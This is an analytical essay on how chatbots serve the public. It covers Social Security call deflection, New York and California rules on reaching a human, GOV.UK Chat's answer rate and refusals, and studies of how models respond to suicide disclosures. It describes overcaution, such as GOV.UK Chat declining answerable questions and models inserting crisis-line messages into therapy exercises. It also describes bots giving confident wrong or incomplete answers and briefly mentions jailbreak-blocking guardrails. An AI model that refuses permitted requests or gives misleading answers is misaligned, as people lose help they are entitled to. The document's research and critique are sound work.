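In customer service, deflection means answering people automatically so that they don't reach a human agent. Managers like it because it is cheap and easy to count. Kagan and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots save up to $0.70 per customer interaction. Resolution is harder to count, and managers can be tempted to treat deflection as evidence that a problem was resolved.

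Suppose 1,000 people each phone a benefits line once. The bot gives 650 of them a stock answer and they hang up. The other 350 ask for an employee and get one. Of the 650, 400 hear the right answer and 250 hear the wrong one, such as a woman who asks how to report a new part-time job and is told how to apply for a pension.

The line's managers can report that they served all 1,000 callers and deflected 65% of them. If they survey only callers who spoke to an employee, they can also report that 87% of callers had their problem solved. But the line solved the problems of only 71% of all callers, 400 through the bot and about 305 through employees. The woman with the new job counts as served, and because the managers don't survey her, their records contain no evidence otherwise.

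The following week would show that something was wrong:

| First call | People | Phoned again within a week | Went to an office | Did nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right stock answer | 400 | 20 | 0 | 380 |
| Wrong stock answer | 250 | 150 | 60 | 40 |

The managers can't tell which row a caller belongs to, but they know that 170 of the 650 deflected callers (26%) phoned again. If other records show that about 5% of people phone again within a week even after getting the help they needed, the managers can calculate a minimum number of failures. The number of unhelped callers, *x*, is smallest if all of them phoned again. In that case *x* + 0.05(650 − *x*) = 170, so the bot failed to help at least about 145 people.

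The true number is 250, because repeat calls don't include anyone who went to an office or gave up. Those who gave up may be the worst off, but they can't be told apart from the satisfied callers in the top row. To find them, someone would have to survey a sample of deflected callers. Repeat calls also inflate the usual success figure. If each of the 170 gets some response the second time, the number of callers "served" rises to 1,170, and a bot that gave more wrong answers would have pushed the total higher.

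A week is a sensible period for a lost card or a missing form, but it would miss the woman with the new job. She may believe she has done what the agency needs until it asks for money back months later. A longer period would catch more cases like hers but also more unrelated calls, so an agency using one would need to match calls by topic as well as by phone number.

### Why people avoid the bot

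Some callers ask for an employee before the bot has tried to help. Kagan and colleagues ran online experiments to find out why. They describe a chatbot as a gatekeeper, meaning a first stage that handles some requests and passes the rest to an expert.

Participants chose between a live agent and a chatbot to complete a task. If they chose the agent, they waited in line, and the agent always completed the task. If they chose the chatbot, they started immediately, and it succeeded with a probability *p* that they knew in advance. If it failed, they had to wait in line and see an agent anyway. When the wait, the agent and the bot each take 20 seconds, the live-agent option takes 40 seconds and the chatbot option takes 20 + 40(1 − *p*) seconds on average. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, and the bot saves ten seconds on average when *p* is 0.75. Each participant made 33 such choices with varying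 times and probabilities, then sat through three of them, drawn at random, so a careless choice could waste their time.

In the first experiment, which had 597 participants after comprehension and consistency checks, people chose the bot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. When the bot was faster on average, the shortfall was 10 to 70 percentage points. Most of it remained when the researchers described the options as two unnamed waiting processes instead of a bot and an agent. People disliked the uncertainty, and they disliked going through a second stage even when they knew exactly how long it would take. Labelling the first stage as a chatbot reduced the share of people who chose it by at most another 10 points. When a bot and a person offered the same process with the same odds, participants split almost evenly.

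This suggests that a caller who says "agent" at the first prompt may just want to explain her problem only once, and may not mind talking to a machine.

Operators can make people more willing to use a bot. A second experiment compared a bot that reported truthfully when it could not handle a request with one that always offered a solution, right or wrong, keeping the odds and times the same. More people chose the truthful bot when waits were short, but the difference faded with longer waits. Telling people the average total time for each option increased use of the bot in both cases, as did shortening the wait for an agent after the bot failed. The bot McGing described behaved much like the version that always offered a solution, and callers had no working way out of it.

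The experiments cannot show how many people give up after a wrong answer. The stages lasted seconds rather than an hour, the participants were paid volunteers, and every failure led to an agent who solved the problem, so nobody could leave without help. Social Security callers are often older or disabled, and starting again may be much harder for them. The agency could measure how many callers give up, because its call records should show the last stock answer each caller heard and whether the same number called back.

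Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled how chatbots and human agents work together and found that adding a chatbot can improve service quality. On a line where people wait an hour for an employee, a bot that dealt properly with the simple calls would help everybody. This is the strongest argument for the SSA's approach, but it depends on the bot handing over the calls it cannot deal with.

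### Bank chatbots and the right to a person

Bank customers had complained about similar problems before the SSA bot existed. In June 2023 the CFPB published a report on chatbots in consumer finance. It estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Customers described getting stuck in loops with no way to reach a person, and bots that failed to recognise when someone was disputing a charge. Failing to recognise a dispute can also be a legal problem, because banks have duties once a customer raises one. The report drew heavily on complaints, so it doesn't show how common these problems were, and banks have had more than three years to replace the bots it described.

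Regulators have since started to write rules for these loops. On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer protection agency proposed a rule that the city describes as the first of its kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, the rule would apply to phone menus as well as AI chatbots. Businesses would have to tell people at the start that they are not dealing with a human.

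*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that under the proposal, a business that promises customer service would commit a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong information. McGing's call fits that description quite closely. If a business offered no route to a person, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule, and the business would have to prove otherwise. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in line and gives an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a contact form, an email address or a callback with a stated time for the reply.

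The proposal would also require businesses to count interactions that they resolved without a transfer, and interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa's website. The second count is a short-term version of the repeat-contact measure and would show when customers keep having to return to the bot, but 72 hours is too short to catch problems that surface with next month's bill. The required logs would also record whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or got an alternative, but not whether anyone then fixed the problem. Unless the business asked her, it could still count a customer who gave up after one wrong answer as a success.

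The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and the city is taking public comments until December. California has already passed a law, Assembly Bill 1609, which was signed on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer customers a chatbot must, on request, connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or book a callback within one business day. The law defines a chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses. A company could perhaps argue that this definition excludes a bot with a few dozen fixed answers, which New York's wording would cover.

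Both measures apply to businesses, so neither protects people who call the SSA. In September 2025, the agency's best month of the year, callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 19 minutes. The average callback came after about an hour, which would easily meet California's one-day limit. But callers still waiting for a callback when the lines closed lost their place and had to start again with the automated system the next day.

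## GOV.UK Chat and the questions it declines

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, writes a new answer to each question from official guidance, unlike the Social Security bot. Its users therefore see fixed text mostly when it declines to answer. GDS, which built it, has published an answer rate and an accuracy score, but the SSA has published neither for its bot.

### From question to answer

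*Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), the government's launch announcement, includes the sample question "I've just had a baby. How can the government help me?" If a filter finds no personal data in a question, a language model checks for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into breaking its rules. According to GDS, a model then separates greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set.

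The question about the baby goes on to retrieval, a search for relevant guidance. DSIT says the search covers about 100,000 pages, divided into some 700,000 passages. It matches by meaning, so a question about a "heating payment" can find guidance on the Winter Fuel Payment. It also favours current and authoritative pages. The model drafts an answer from the retrieved passages and links to the pages it used.

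Another call to a language model then checks the draft against a numbered list of rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains that the call returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks, such as "3, 4". The user gets the draft only if it breaks none. GDS keeps the detailed rules private, so outsiders can't see how much the ban on giving advice covers.

GOV.UK Chat is unlikely to answer some questions fully. It cannot see anyone's benefit claim or tax record, and it does not search other government sites such as the statistics office's, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice. Its sources also leave out the detailed rule manuals that HMRC, the tax authority, writes for its staff, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

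### What a declined user sees

Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On her third attempt, it said the response had not met the content guidelines, perhaps because it was unclear or misleading, or because it amounted to professional advice, and told her to rephrase. She asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and the chatbot declined again.

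The longer message covers two problems that call for different actions. If Flanagan's wording was unclear, she should rephrase, but if the chatbot classifies any answer as advice, rephrasing wastes her time. GOV.UK has guidance on which gifts are free of inheritance tax. A better message would have told her that the chatbot cannot recommend ways to cut the bill and offered that guidance instead.

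Government designers have also found replies that leave users without an answer. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk describes a review of 200 real question-answer pairs from a system that drew on GOV.UK content. One user asked for the State Pension age. The system replied that it had no specific information and linked to a page where the user could check. The designers sketched a better reply, which gives the age as 66 for most people, explains that it will rise to 67 between May 2026 and March 2028, and offers help planning for retirement.

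Another user wanted the latest accounts of a Scout group. The system suggested searching GOV.UK or making a freedom of information request, which can take weeks. The designers' version sent the user to the public charity register, which lists charities' income and spending. Both original replies offered a next step, so counting replies with links would not have revealed the problem.

### The two pilots

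GDS tested the chatbot on the web and then in the GOV.UK app, and reported the results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Questions per user | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Answers reviewed by the team | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

Neither group was a cross-section of the public. The web pilot began in November 2024 and was open to up to 15,000 people with questions about business rules and support, according to *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. The app pilot ran for four weeks on Apple's test system, so everyone in it had an iPhone.

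In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased a question, even though the chatbot could have handled the subject. GDS has not published how many people this affected. It reported that the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, but not how many ordinary questions they stopped by mistake.

### Asking back and answering in part

GDS responded to the phrasing problem by letting the chatbot ask clarifying questions. Suppose a woman types, "Can I still get it if my boyfriend moves in?" "It" could mean Universal Credit, Child Benefit or a council tax discount, which have different rules. The chatbot can guess, decline, or ask which one she means.

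In GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), most of the few hallucinations that the team saw came in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Declining such questions avoids the errors that come from guessing, but it penalises people for vague writing. Asking her which payment she means avoids both problems if she knows what the payment is called, but she has to wait again (answers took 10.7 seconds on average). A reply that lists the likely payments would help her more than an open question.

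When the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer. People may well prefer this to a refusal, but they can mistake it for a complete answer.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, found this weakness in a reply when it tested the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes asking whether a person on a £33,000 pension had to return the winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident no. But the charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner who also earns £5,000 a year from a part-time job might have to repay. The reply later suggested checking the threshold, but some readers would have stopped by then. Putting the condition first would fix this: "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less. Include any other pensions, wages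 and rent."

The remaining remedy is to suggest a next step, which for now is usually a link. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their records. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) reports that GDS was exploring a handover to departments' customer support in December 2025. Three months later, GDS still described this as a longer-term aim.

### What 88% and 90% leave out

In March 2026 GDS reported that the chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions and that its accuracy was 90%, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. Out of every 100 in-scope questions, 12 get no answer. If the accuracy score applies to the other 88, about 79 get an accurate answer and about 9 get an inaccurate one.

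GDS's assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and answers labelled inaccurate often address only part of a question. GDS does not explain whether a clarifying question or a partial answer counts as an answer towards the 88%.

The answer rate also leaves out questions that GDS considers out of scope. The team reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, about half of the 2,670 that users asked. If those were all the in-scope questions, the rate covers only about half of what people typed. The rest would include greetings and jokes, but perhaps also questions from people who needed help just as much, such as those asking where their payment was.

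Unanswered questions outnumbered flawed answers by 12 to 9, but the flaws varied greatly in how much harm they could do. Flanagan asked about tax on rental income, and the reply left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with almost no expenses loses nothing from that omission. LITRG asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, and the chatbot replied that no tax would be due. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill. A count of inaccurate answers treats these two replies as equal. The harm from a refusal varies just as much, depending on whether the user is merely curious or has a form due tomorrow.

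The two numbers also depend on each other, because a stricter final check would stop some of the 79 good answers as well as some of the 9 flawed ones. Whether the checks are too strict depends on what the 12 people would have received if the chatbot had answered. If half of them would have got an accurate answer, six people lost good information so that six others could avoid bad information. That may be reasonable for questions about tax on a house but not for questions about an office's opening hours. If 11 of the 12 would have got an accurate answer, the checks are far too strict. DSIT says the system keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, so GDS could probably find out by scoring a sample of withheld drafts, at least for questions that got as far as a draft.

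User satisfaction doesn't settle the matter either. In the app survey, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people responded, about 7% of the pilot's users. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on satisfaction would be about 14 percentage points either way, and people who gave up after a refusal may have been less likely to respond. Ratings were similar in the first experiment, reported in early 2024, where nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

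### A misleading answer or a phone queue

GDS has good reasons for holding that no answer is better than a misleading one. In its first experiment, some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Which? explains that someone who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own wrong advice in narrow circumstances, but that is hard to argue when the chatbot repeatedly reminds users to check the guidance. The person giving a house to their sister would have been much better off with a refusal.

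The argument is weaker when the user has no easy alternative. For example, a warehouse worker who gets Child Benefit for her son might ask the chatbot whether she has to tell anyone that he has just left college. If it declines, her only other option is the helpline, which she can call only in her lunch break. According to the launch announcement, helplines will stay open and some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, but it gives no waiting times. If she gives up, as millions of callers to the US Social Security line did, the payments may continue and she may have to pay them back.

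An incomplete answer such as "Yes, report it" could serve her better than none. It would protect her even if it left out an exception that might let her keep the money for a few more weeks. A wrong "no" would be worse than a refusal, because she would stop looking. So GDS's rule is more persuasive for answers that would reassure people or put them off claiming than for answers that would prompt an easy, safe action. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK raised a similar worry that the chatbot might give information that dissuades people from requesting social security.

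A user whose question is declined may also ask another chatbot. Tests by the ODI, a British non-profit that works on open data, found that general chatbots were mostly accurate on questions about government, but some of their answers were seriously wrong and others included too much unrelated detail. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate on these questions than widely used consumer assistants. A refusal can therefore send someone to a less reliable source, although the drafts that GOV.UK Chat withholds are presumably worse than its average answer.

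The best defence of declining questions is that it could work well alongside the phone lines. The government cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. If those callers stopped phoning, the warehouse worker would get through sooner. That depends on people with answerable questions using the chatbot, and the government has not yet published evidence that queues have shortened.

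### Since the launch

GOV.UK Chat became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, and the government announced it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and it was performing as well as in the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If half of those questions were in scope and the March rates held, about 900 went unanswered and about 660 got an answer that fell short.

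GDS has not published a new answer rate or accuracy score since the launch. Its July update, *GOV.UK app* (2026), reports over 600,000 downloads for the whole app. LITRG's tests suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but the sample was small and covered no other subject.

GDS also hasn't published results by literacy, disability or language. According to its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS has designed the chatbot to work with screen readers and larger text, and is now working on help for people who struggle to ask a first question, especially those new to AI. These steps are sensible, but they don't show whether the chatbot refuses to answer such users more often.

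People who read too little English or lack a fairly recent smartphone cannot use GOV.UK Chat. The government told Which? that it does not offer translation because it cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. People who need a translation therefore get no answer rather than a doubtful one, as users do when the chatbot declines a question. Lizzie Cho, who runs a charity in North Kensington, told Big Issue that the chatbot would probably help people with higher literacy who already trust public services, and might exclude those in the most urgent need.

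GDS could start testing her prediction without asking users about their literacy. It could use the logs it already keeps to compare refusal rates for questions with and without spelling mistakes, or for short and long questions. If the chatbot declined 20% of misspelt questions and 10% of the rest on the same topics, the team would know that people who write less fluently were getting less help. It would still need to test the chatbot with disabled people and people with limited English, because the logs don't include those who never managed to ask a question.

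## Crisis-line messages for people who mention suicide

Users whom GOV.UK Chat turns away have to work out where else to ask, but chatbots usually direct people who mention suicide to another source of help, most often a crisis line such as 988 in the United States. A language model may write the surrounding sentences, but the number and the advice to use it hardly vary between users.

### Why chatbots give out the number

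*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the 988 crisis line reduces the immediate risk to callers. It reports that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, and that half of the adults who need mental health care get none. It also quotes OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

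Chatbots have sometimes missed signs that a user may be suicidal. Ajmani and colleagues mention a few public cases, some of which led to legal action, in which teenagers in crisis turned to a chatbot and its failures may have contributed to serious harm or death. Nobody has established how common these failures are or how much they contributed. But because the possible harm is so grave and a referral is so easy to add, operators have good reason to include one whenever they are in doubt.

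A chatbot can also detect the danger and still give the wrong referral. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes tests from late 2024 in which ChatGPT consistently gave an old hotline number instead of 988. ChatGPT also frequently avoided a direct answer when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has since replaced the tested models, but the wrong number is still a strong argument for storing the referral as fixed text.

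Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Operators must also report on how they use their referral procedures (Tang, Qian and colleagues, *Beyond the Single Turn*, 2026). Illinois went further and prohibited AI from providing mental health services (Sentio University, *New Sentio Research*).

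Compliance with the Californian duty is easy to check by looking for a referral in the reply. But Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do when the user declines the referral. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage operators to use standard replies that are easy to defend in court, with little attention to the person. An operator could comply fully and report thousands of referrals without knowing whether anyone called, much as the Social Security Administration counted callers as served without knowing whether it had helped them.

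### How many people call

The best figures come from search engines, which began putting crisis numbers on their results pages in 2010. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on an advertisement for the US crisis line that ran for 16 days in 2019. Google displayed it 16,505 times to people whose searches related to suicide. They clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, or one call for every 163 displays.

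The rate for individuals was probably higher, since someone who searched five times could count as five displays. Some of the searchers were presumably students or worried relatives with no need to call. Google also has its own notice with the crisis number, which probably often appeared above the advertisement, and the study did not count calls that came from the notice. Onie and colleagues mention US reports that such notices have sometimes raised calls to the hotline by 10%. So a low response rate can still lead many people to call, and at a low cost, which was $13.57 per call for the advertisement.

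People in the most danger may be the hardest to reach this way. A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, advertised a page with stories from people who had lived through a crisis, calming activities and links to services. People searching for help clicked on the advertisement 6.3% of the time, but those whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts or intent clicked only 3.5%. This fits what psychologists call help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help.

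Clicks rarely led to a conversation in Quebec either. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that 1.93% of clicks on a campaign about suicide ended in a crisis chat, compared with 0.38% for a campaign about anxiety and depression.

Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied what people in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan searched for after seeing a notice. They found no link between the notices and later searches for harmful information, and no measurable increase in searches for help. About 39% of people who clicked on a notice searched for suicide-related terms again, compared with 40% of those who didn't. But the researchers could not see phone calls, so they would have missed anyone who dialled the number straight from the notice. The study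 is therefore stronger evidence that the notices are harmless than that they don't help, and Cheng and Yom-Tov recommend keeping them.

### After the user declines

If so few people take up a referral, chatbots will often have to reply to someone who has just declined one. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested how they do this by running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a statement about suicide, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined it, up to ten times, saying things like "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The simulated user then changed the subject to medieval history, so the researchers could see whether the chatbot would bring up the referral again.

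Every conversation included a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply, and nearly all of these named a specific service. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Out of ten refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

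The number of refusals a chatbot continues through is a poor measure of quality on its own, because a stored message that repeated the same crisis-line number every time would get the maximum score of ten. The table shows some other things Nepal and colleagues counted. The first three columns are shares of replies to a refusal, and the last is a share of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
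|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved much like a stored message, repeating the referral and almost never asking whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once, but it asked about safety in every reply to a refusal and repeated the referral in about three-quarters of conversations after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early but hardly ever returned to the referral, which is more worrying. GPT-5.6 Luna usually urged outside help, asked about safety and offered to keep talking, so a chatbot can do all three.

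In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped repeating the referral sooner. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines, while the Claude models had started near zero and had little room to fall. The study cannot explain the change. Developers may have decided that repetition annoys people, or the change may be a side effect of making the models more agreeable.

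The chatbots rarely asked what was stopping the user from getting help, doing so in only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help. That average is weighted toward the chatbots that repeated themselves most (Gemini 3.7 Flash alone wrote about one in six of these replies), but even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only 12.2% of its replies to a refusal. Courses that teach the public to help someone who is suicidal treat asking this as a central step, because a person who fears the cost of treatment needs a different answer from one who fears that a parent will find out.

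The chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17). Claude Opus 5, for example, replied to a first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Many people would find that comforting, but a user who believes a chatbot is enough has less reason to tell a friend, who, unlike the chatbot, could come over and stay the night.

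These conversations differ from real ones in ways that could matter. The scripted user never explained a refusal or wavered, while a real person might mention a reason that the chatbot could respond to. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps, and only in English. A language model did most of the scoring, though its judgments matched a human rater's 91% of the time in a sample of 100 replies.

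An older model was much less likely to encourage further conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2-32b, a model whose code and training data are public. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees in the United States played fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They then labelled the model's 829 replies. Almost all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to contact someone, and 41% named a specific service. Only 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as clients disclosed more risk factors. By the seventh disclosure, the model was about a sixth as likely to invite the client to keep talking as it was at the start.

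That 14% is not a reliable estimate for chatbots in general. In the 2026 audit, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue in at least 82.5% of their replies to a refusal. Those models were newer, and the scripted user said outright that they wanted to keep talking, which the fictional clients in the OLMo test did not. But people seldom say what they want from a conversation about suicide, so the OLMo test covers a situation that the later audit left out. If a reply is kind, recommends a therapist and then stops, the user may well think the chatbot is politely ending the conversation.

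### How people describe being referred

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. Most were dealing with a painful event such as a death or a break-up, worsening mental illness, or feeling generally overwhelmed, and four described active suicidal thoughts. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly referred them to one. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and the respondent eventually went to sleep.

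Even if all 53 had received a referral, which the survey doesn't establish, a result of zero would be compatible with a true calling rate of nearly 6%, well above the rate for the search advertisement. The survey was also open only to people who had used AI in a crisis, so it missed anyone who had phoned 988 instead. But the reasons people gave are informative. About a third feared that another person would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. A phone number doesn't ease either concern, because a person answers the call.

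Many of them took other useful steps. After talking to the chatbot, 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" until they could call their therapist in the morning. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have done the same anyway. Still, if calls to a crisis line were the only measure of success, all of these conversations would have counted as failures.

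Tang and colleagues asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate the effect of refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). On average, the professionals rated refusals somewhat higher (4.07) than the users did (3.64). Both averages are close to the neutral point of 4, and with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also took their examples from news stories and online complaints, which probably lowered the ratings.

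In interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals, the professionals mostly wanted chatbots to refer people to human care. One reasoned that nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret what a chatbot writes, so deferring to a professional is the safest choice. Another pointed out that a clinician can observe someone's mood, which a chatbot cannot. But one thought that a bare crisis number could make people feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and another thought that someone already feeling hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

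One user said that when ChatGPT would no longer discuss a subject, he felt angry and sad, as if he were losing a friend. He later decided that it had been right to send him for help, and he wished he had listened earlier. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he had help nearby. Another user accepted that the system was only trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. A third avoided 988 because she feared a visit from the police. Her fear has some basis, since crisis lines can trace a caller's location and alert the police in some situations, such as when they believe someone is in imminent danger.

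These accounts make it risky to judge a referral by the user's first reaction. Users and professionals together rated the long-term effects of refusals at 4.07 and the short-term effects at 3.49. But the man who changed his mind had help close by, and a referral is much less useful to someone who has already tried the recommended service or cannot afford it.

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" for the harm that some users describe. They describe a chatbot that listens warmly for some time, then switches to a scripted disclaimer because of a safety rule. The person may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to ask anyone for help. Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, a psychological theory of the bonds people form with those they depend on, and on the rule that therapists should not abruptly abandon a client.

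Ni and Yang suggest that a chatbot should explain its limits before any crisis arises. When a safety rule applies, the chatbot would first acknowledge what the person feels and explain the rule in plain words. It would then offer a few options, such as a breathing exercise, a message to a friend or a call to a helpline, and make clear that the limit is not the user's fault. Most of this is sensible and would be easy to do. But the helpline comes up only after several steps, which is too late for someone in immediate danger. Ni and Yang present both the harm and the remedy as hypotheses. Their evidence is mainly users' reports, including an anonymous social media post, and they have not tested the remedy.

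### Crisis numbers in the middle of therapy

A referral can also interrupt care. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient recounts a frightening memory as if it were happening and learns from experience that the distress is bearable. The therapist says little and keeps the patient talking. A chatbot in the therapist's role may mistake the memory for an emergency and respond with a crisis-line message.

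For *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues gave four models 250 artificial scenes based on this treatment and had three other models judge the replies. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up a crisis line or the emergency services during the exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139, Qwen 3.5 for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 2. In one scene a patient recalled a past assault, and Qwen urged her to contact the emergency services as though the attack were still happening. Sonnet's low count suggests that developers can largely avoid this mistake.

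Sonnet had more trouble in a second test, in which the models helped clients question unhelpful thoughts. The researchers took ordinary exercises, on subjects such as housework or sleep, and added a remark about thoughts of self-harm. The share of Sonnet's replies with safety text rose from 0.7% to 31%. Sonnet typically acknowledged the remark, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The researchers counted this as interference, but a human therapist would also have good reason to check after such a remark, so the scoring may be at fault.

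Other reasons for caution are that no clinician scored the replies and that the judges often disagreed about whether a reply suited the therapy (one gave an average score of 0.52 and another 0.90). Only six scenes involved imminent risk, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet in those scenes, 0.72 and 0.33. The researchers did not compare the same model with and without safety training, so they cannot establish that the training caused the problem. It is still reasonable to conclude that some models confuse remembered danger with present danger. A filter that replaced the whole reply with a crisis number whenever a patient mentioned violence would do worse, because the patient would get no therapy.

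### What nobody has measured

Researchers know a good deal about what chatbots write after someone mentions suicide and less about how people feel when they read it, but they do not know whether these responses change suicidal behaviour. The 2026 audit involved no real users, the therapists who tested OLMo were acting, and the surveys relied on memory and opinion. People's feelings about a response are an unreliable guide to its effect, because someone may resent a message that led them to help or take comfort in a conversation that delayed it.

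A large operator could fill part of this gap quickly. Suppose that 0.6% of users call a crisis line after seeing its number, as with the search advertisement, and that asking what stands in the way would double this to 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

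With p₁ = 0.006 and p₂ = 0.012, n is about 3,900 users per group. At 1.2 million people a week, ChatGPT would have enough users for both groups in a little over an hour. Everyone in the trial would get the crisis number, so nobody would lose the protection users have now.

Such a trial would still leave the main question open, because an operator can count taps on a call button but can't tell whether the person stayed on the line or was safer a week later. To find that out, researchers would have to contact people afterwards, with their consent, and the most distressed might be the least likely to reply. Deaths are rare even in this group, so a trial would need far more people to detect any effect on them. For the foreseeable future, operators will have to choose a policy without knowing its effect on deaths.

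### Repeating the referral or staying in the conversation

The argument for repeating the referral is that a chatbot cannot see the user or send anyone to help, while a trained person on a crisis line can at least arrange for help to come. People in a crisis also change their minds, so someone who refuses at first may accept later. Repetition has little downside, and if even one person in a hundred accepts at the third or fourth attempt, thousands would call a crisis line at a service with more than a million such users a week.

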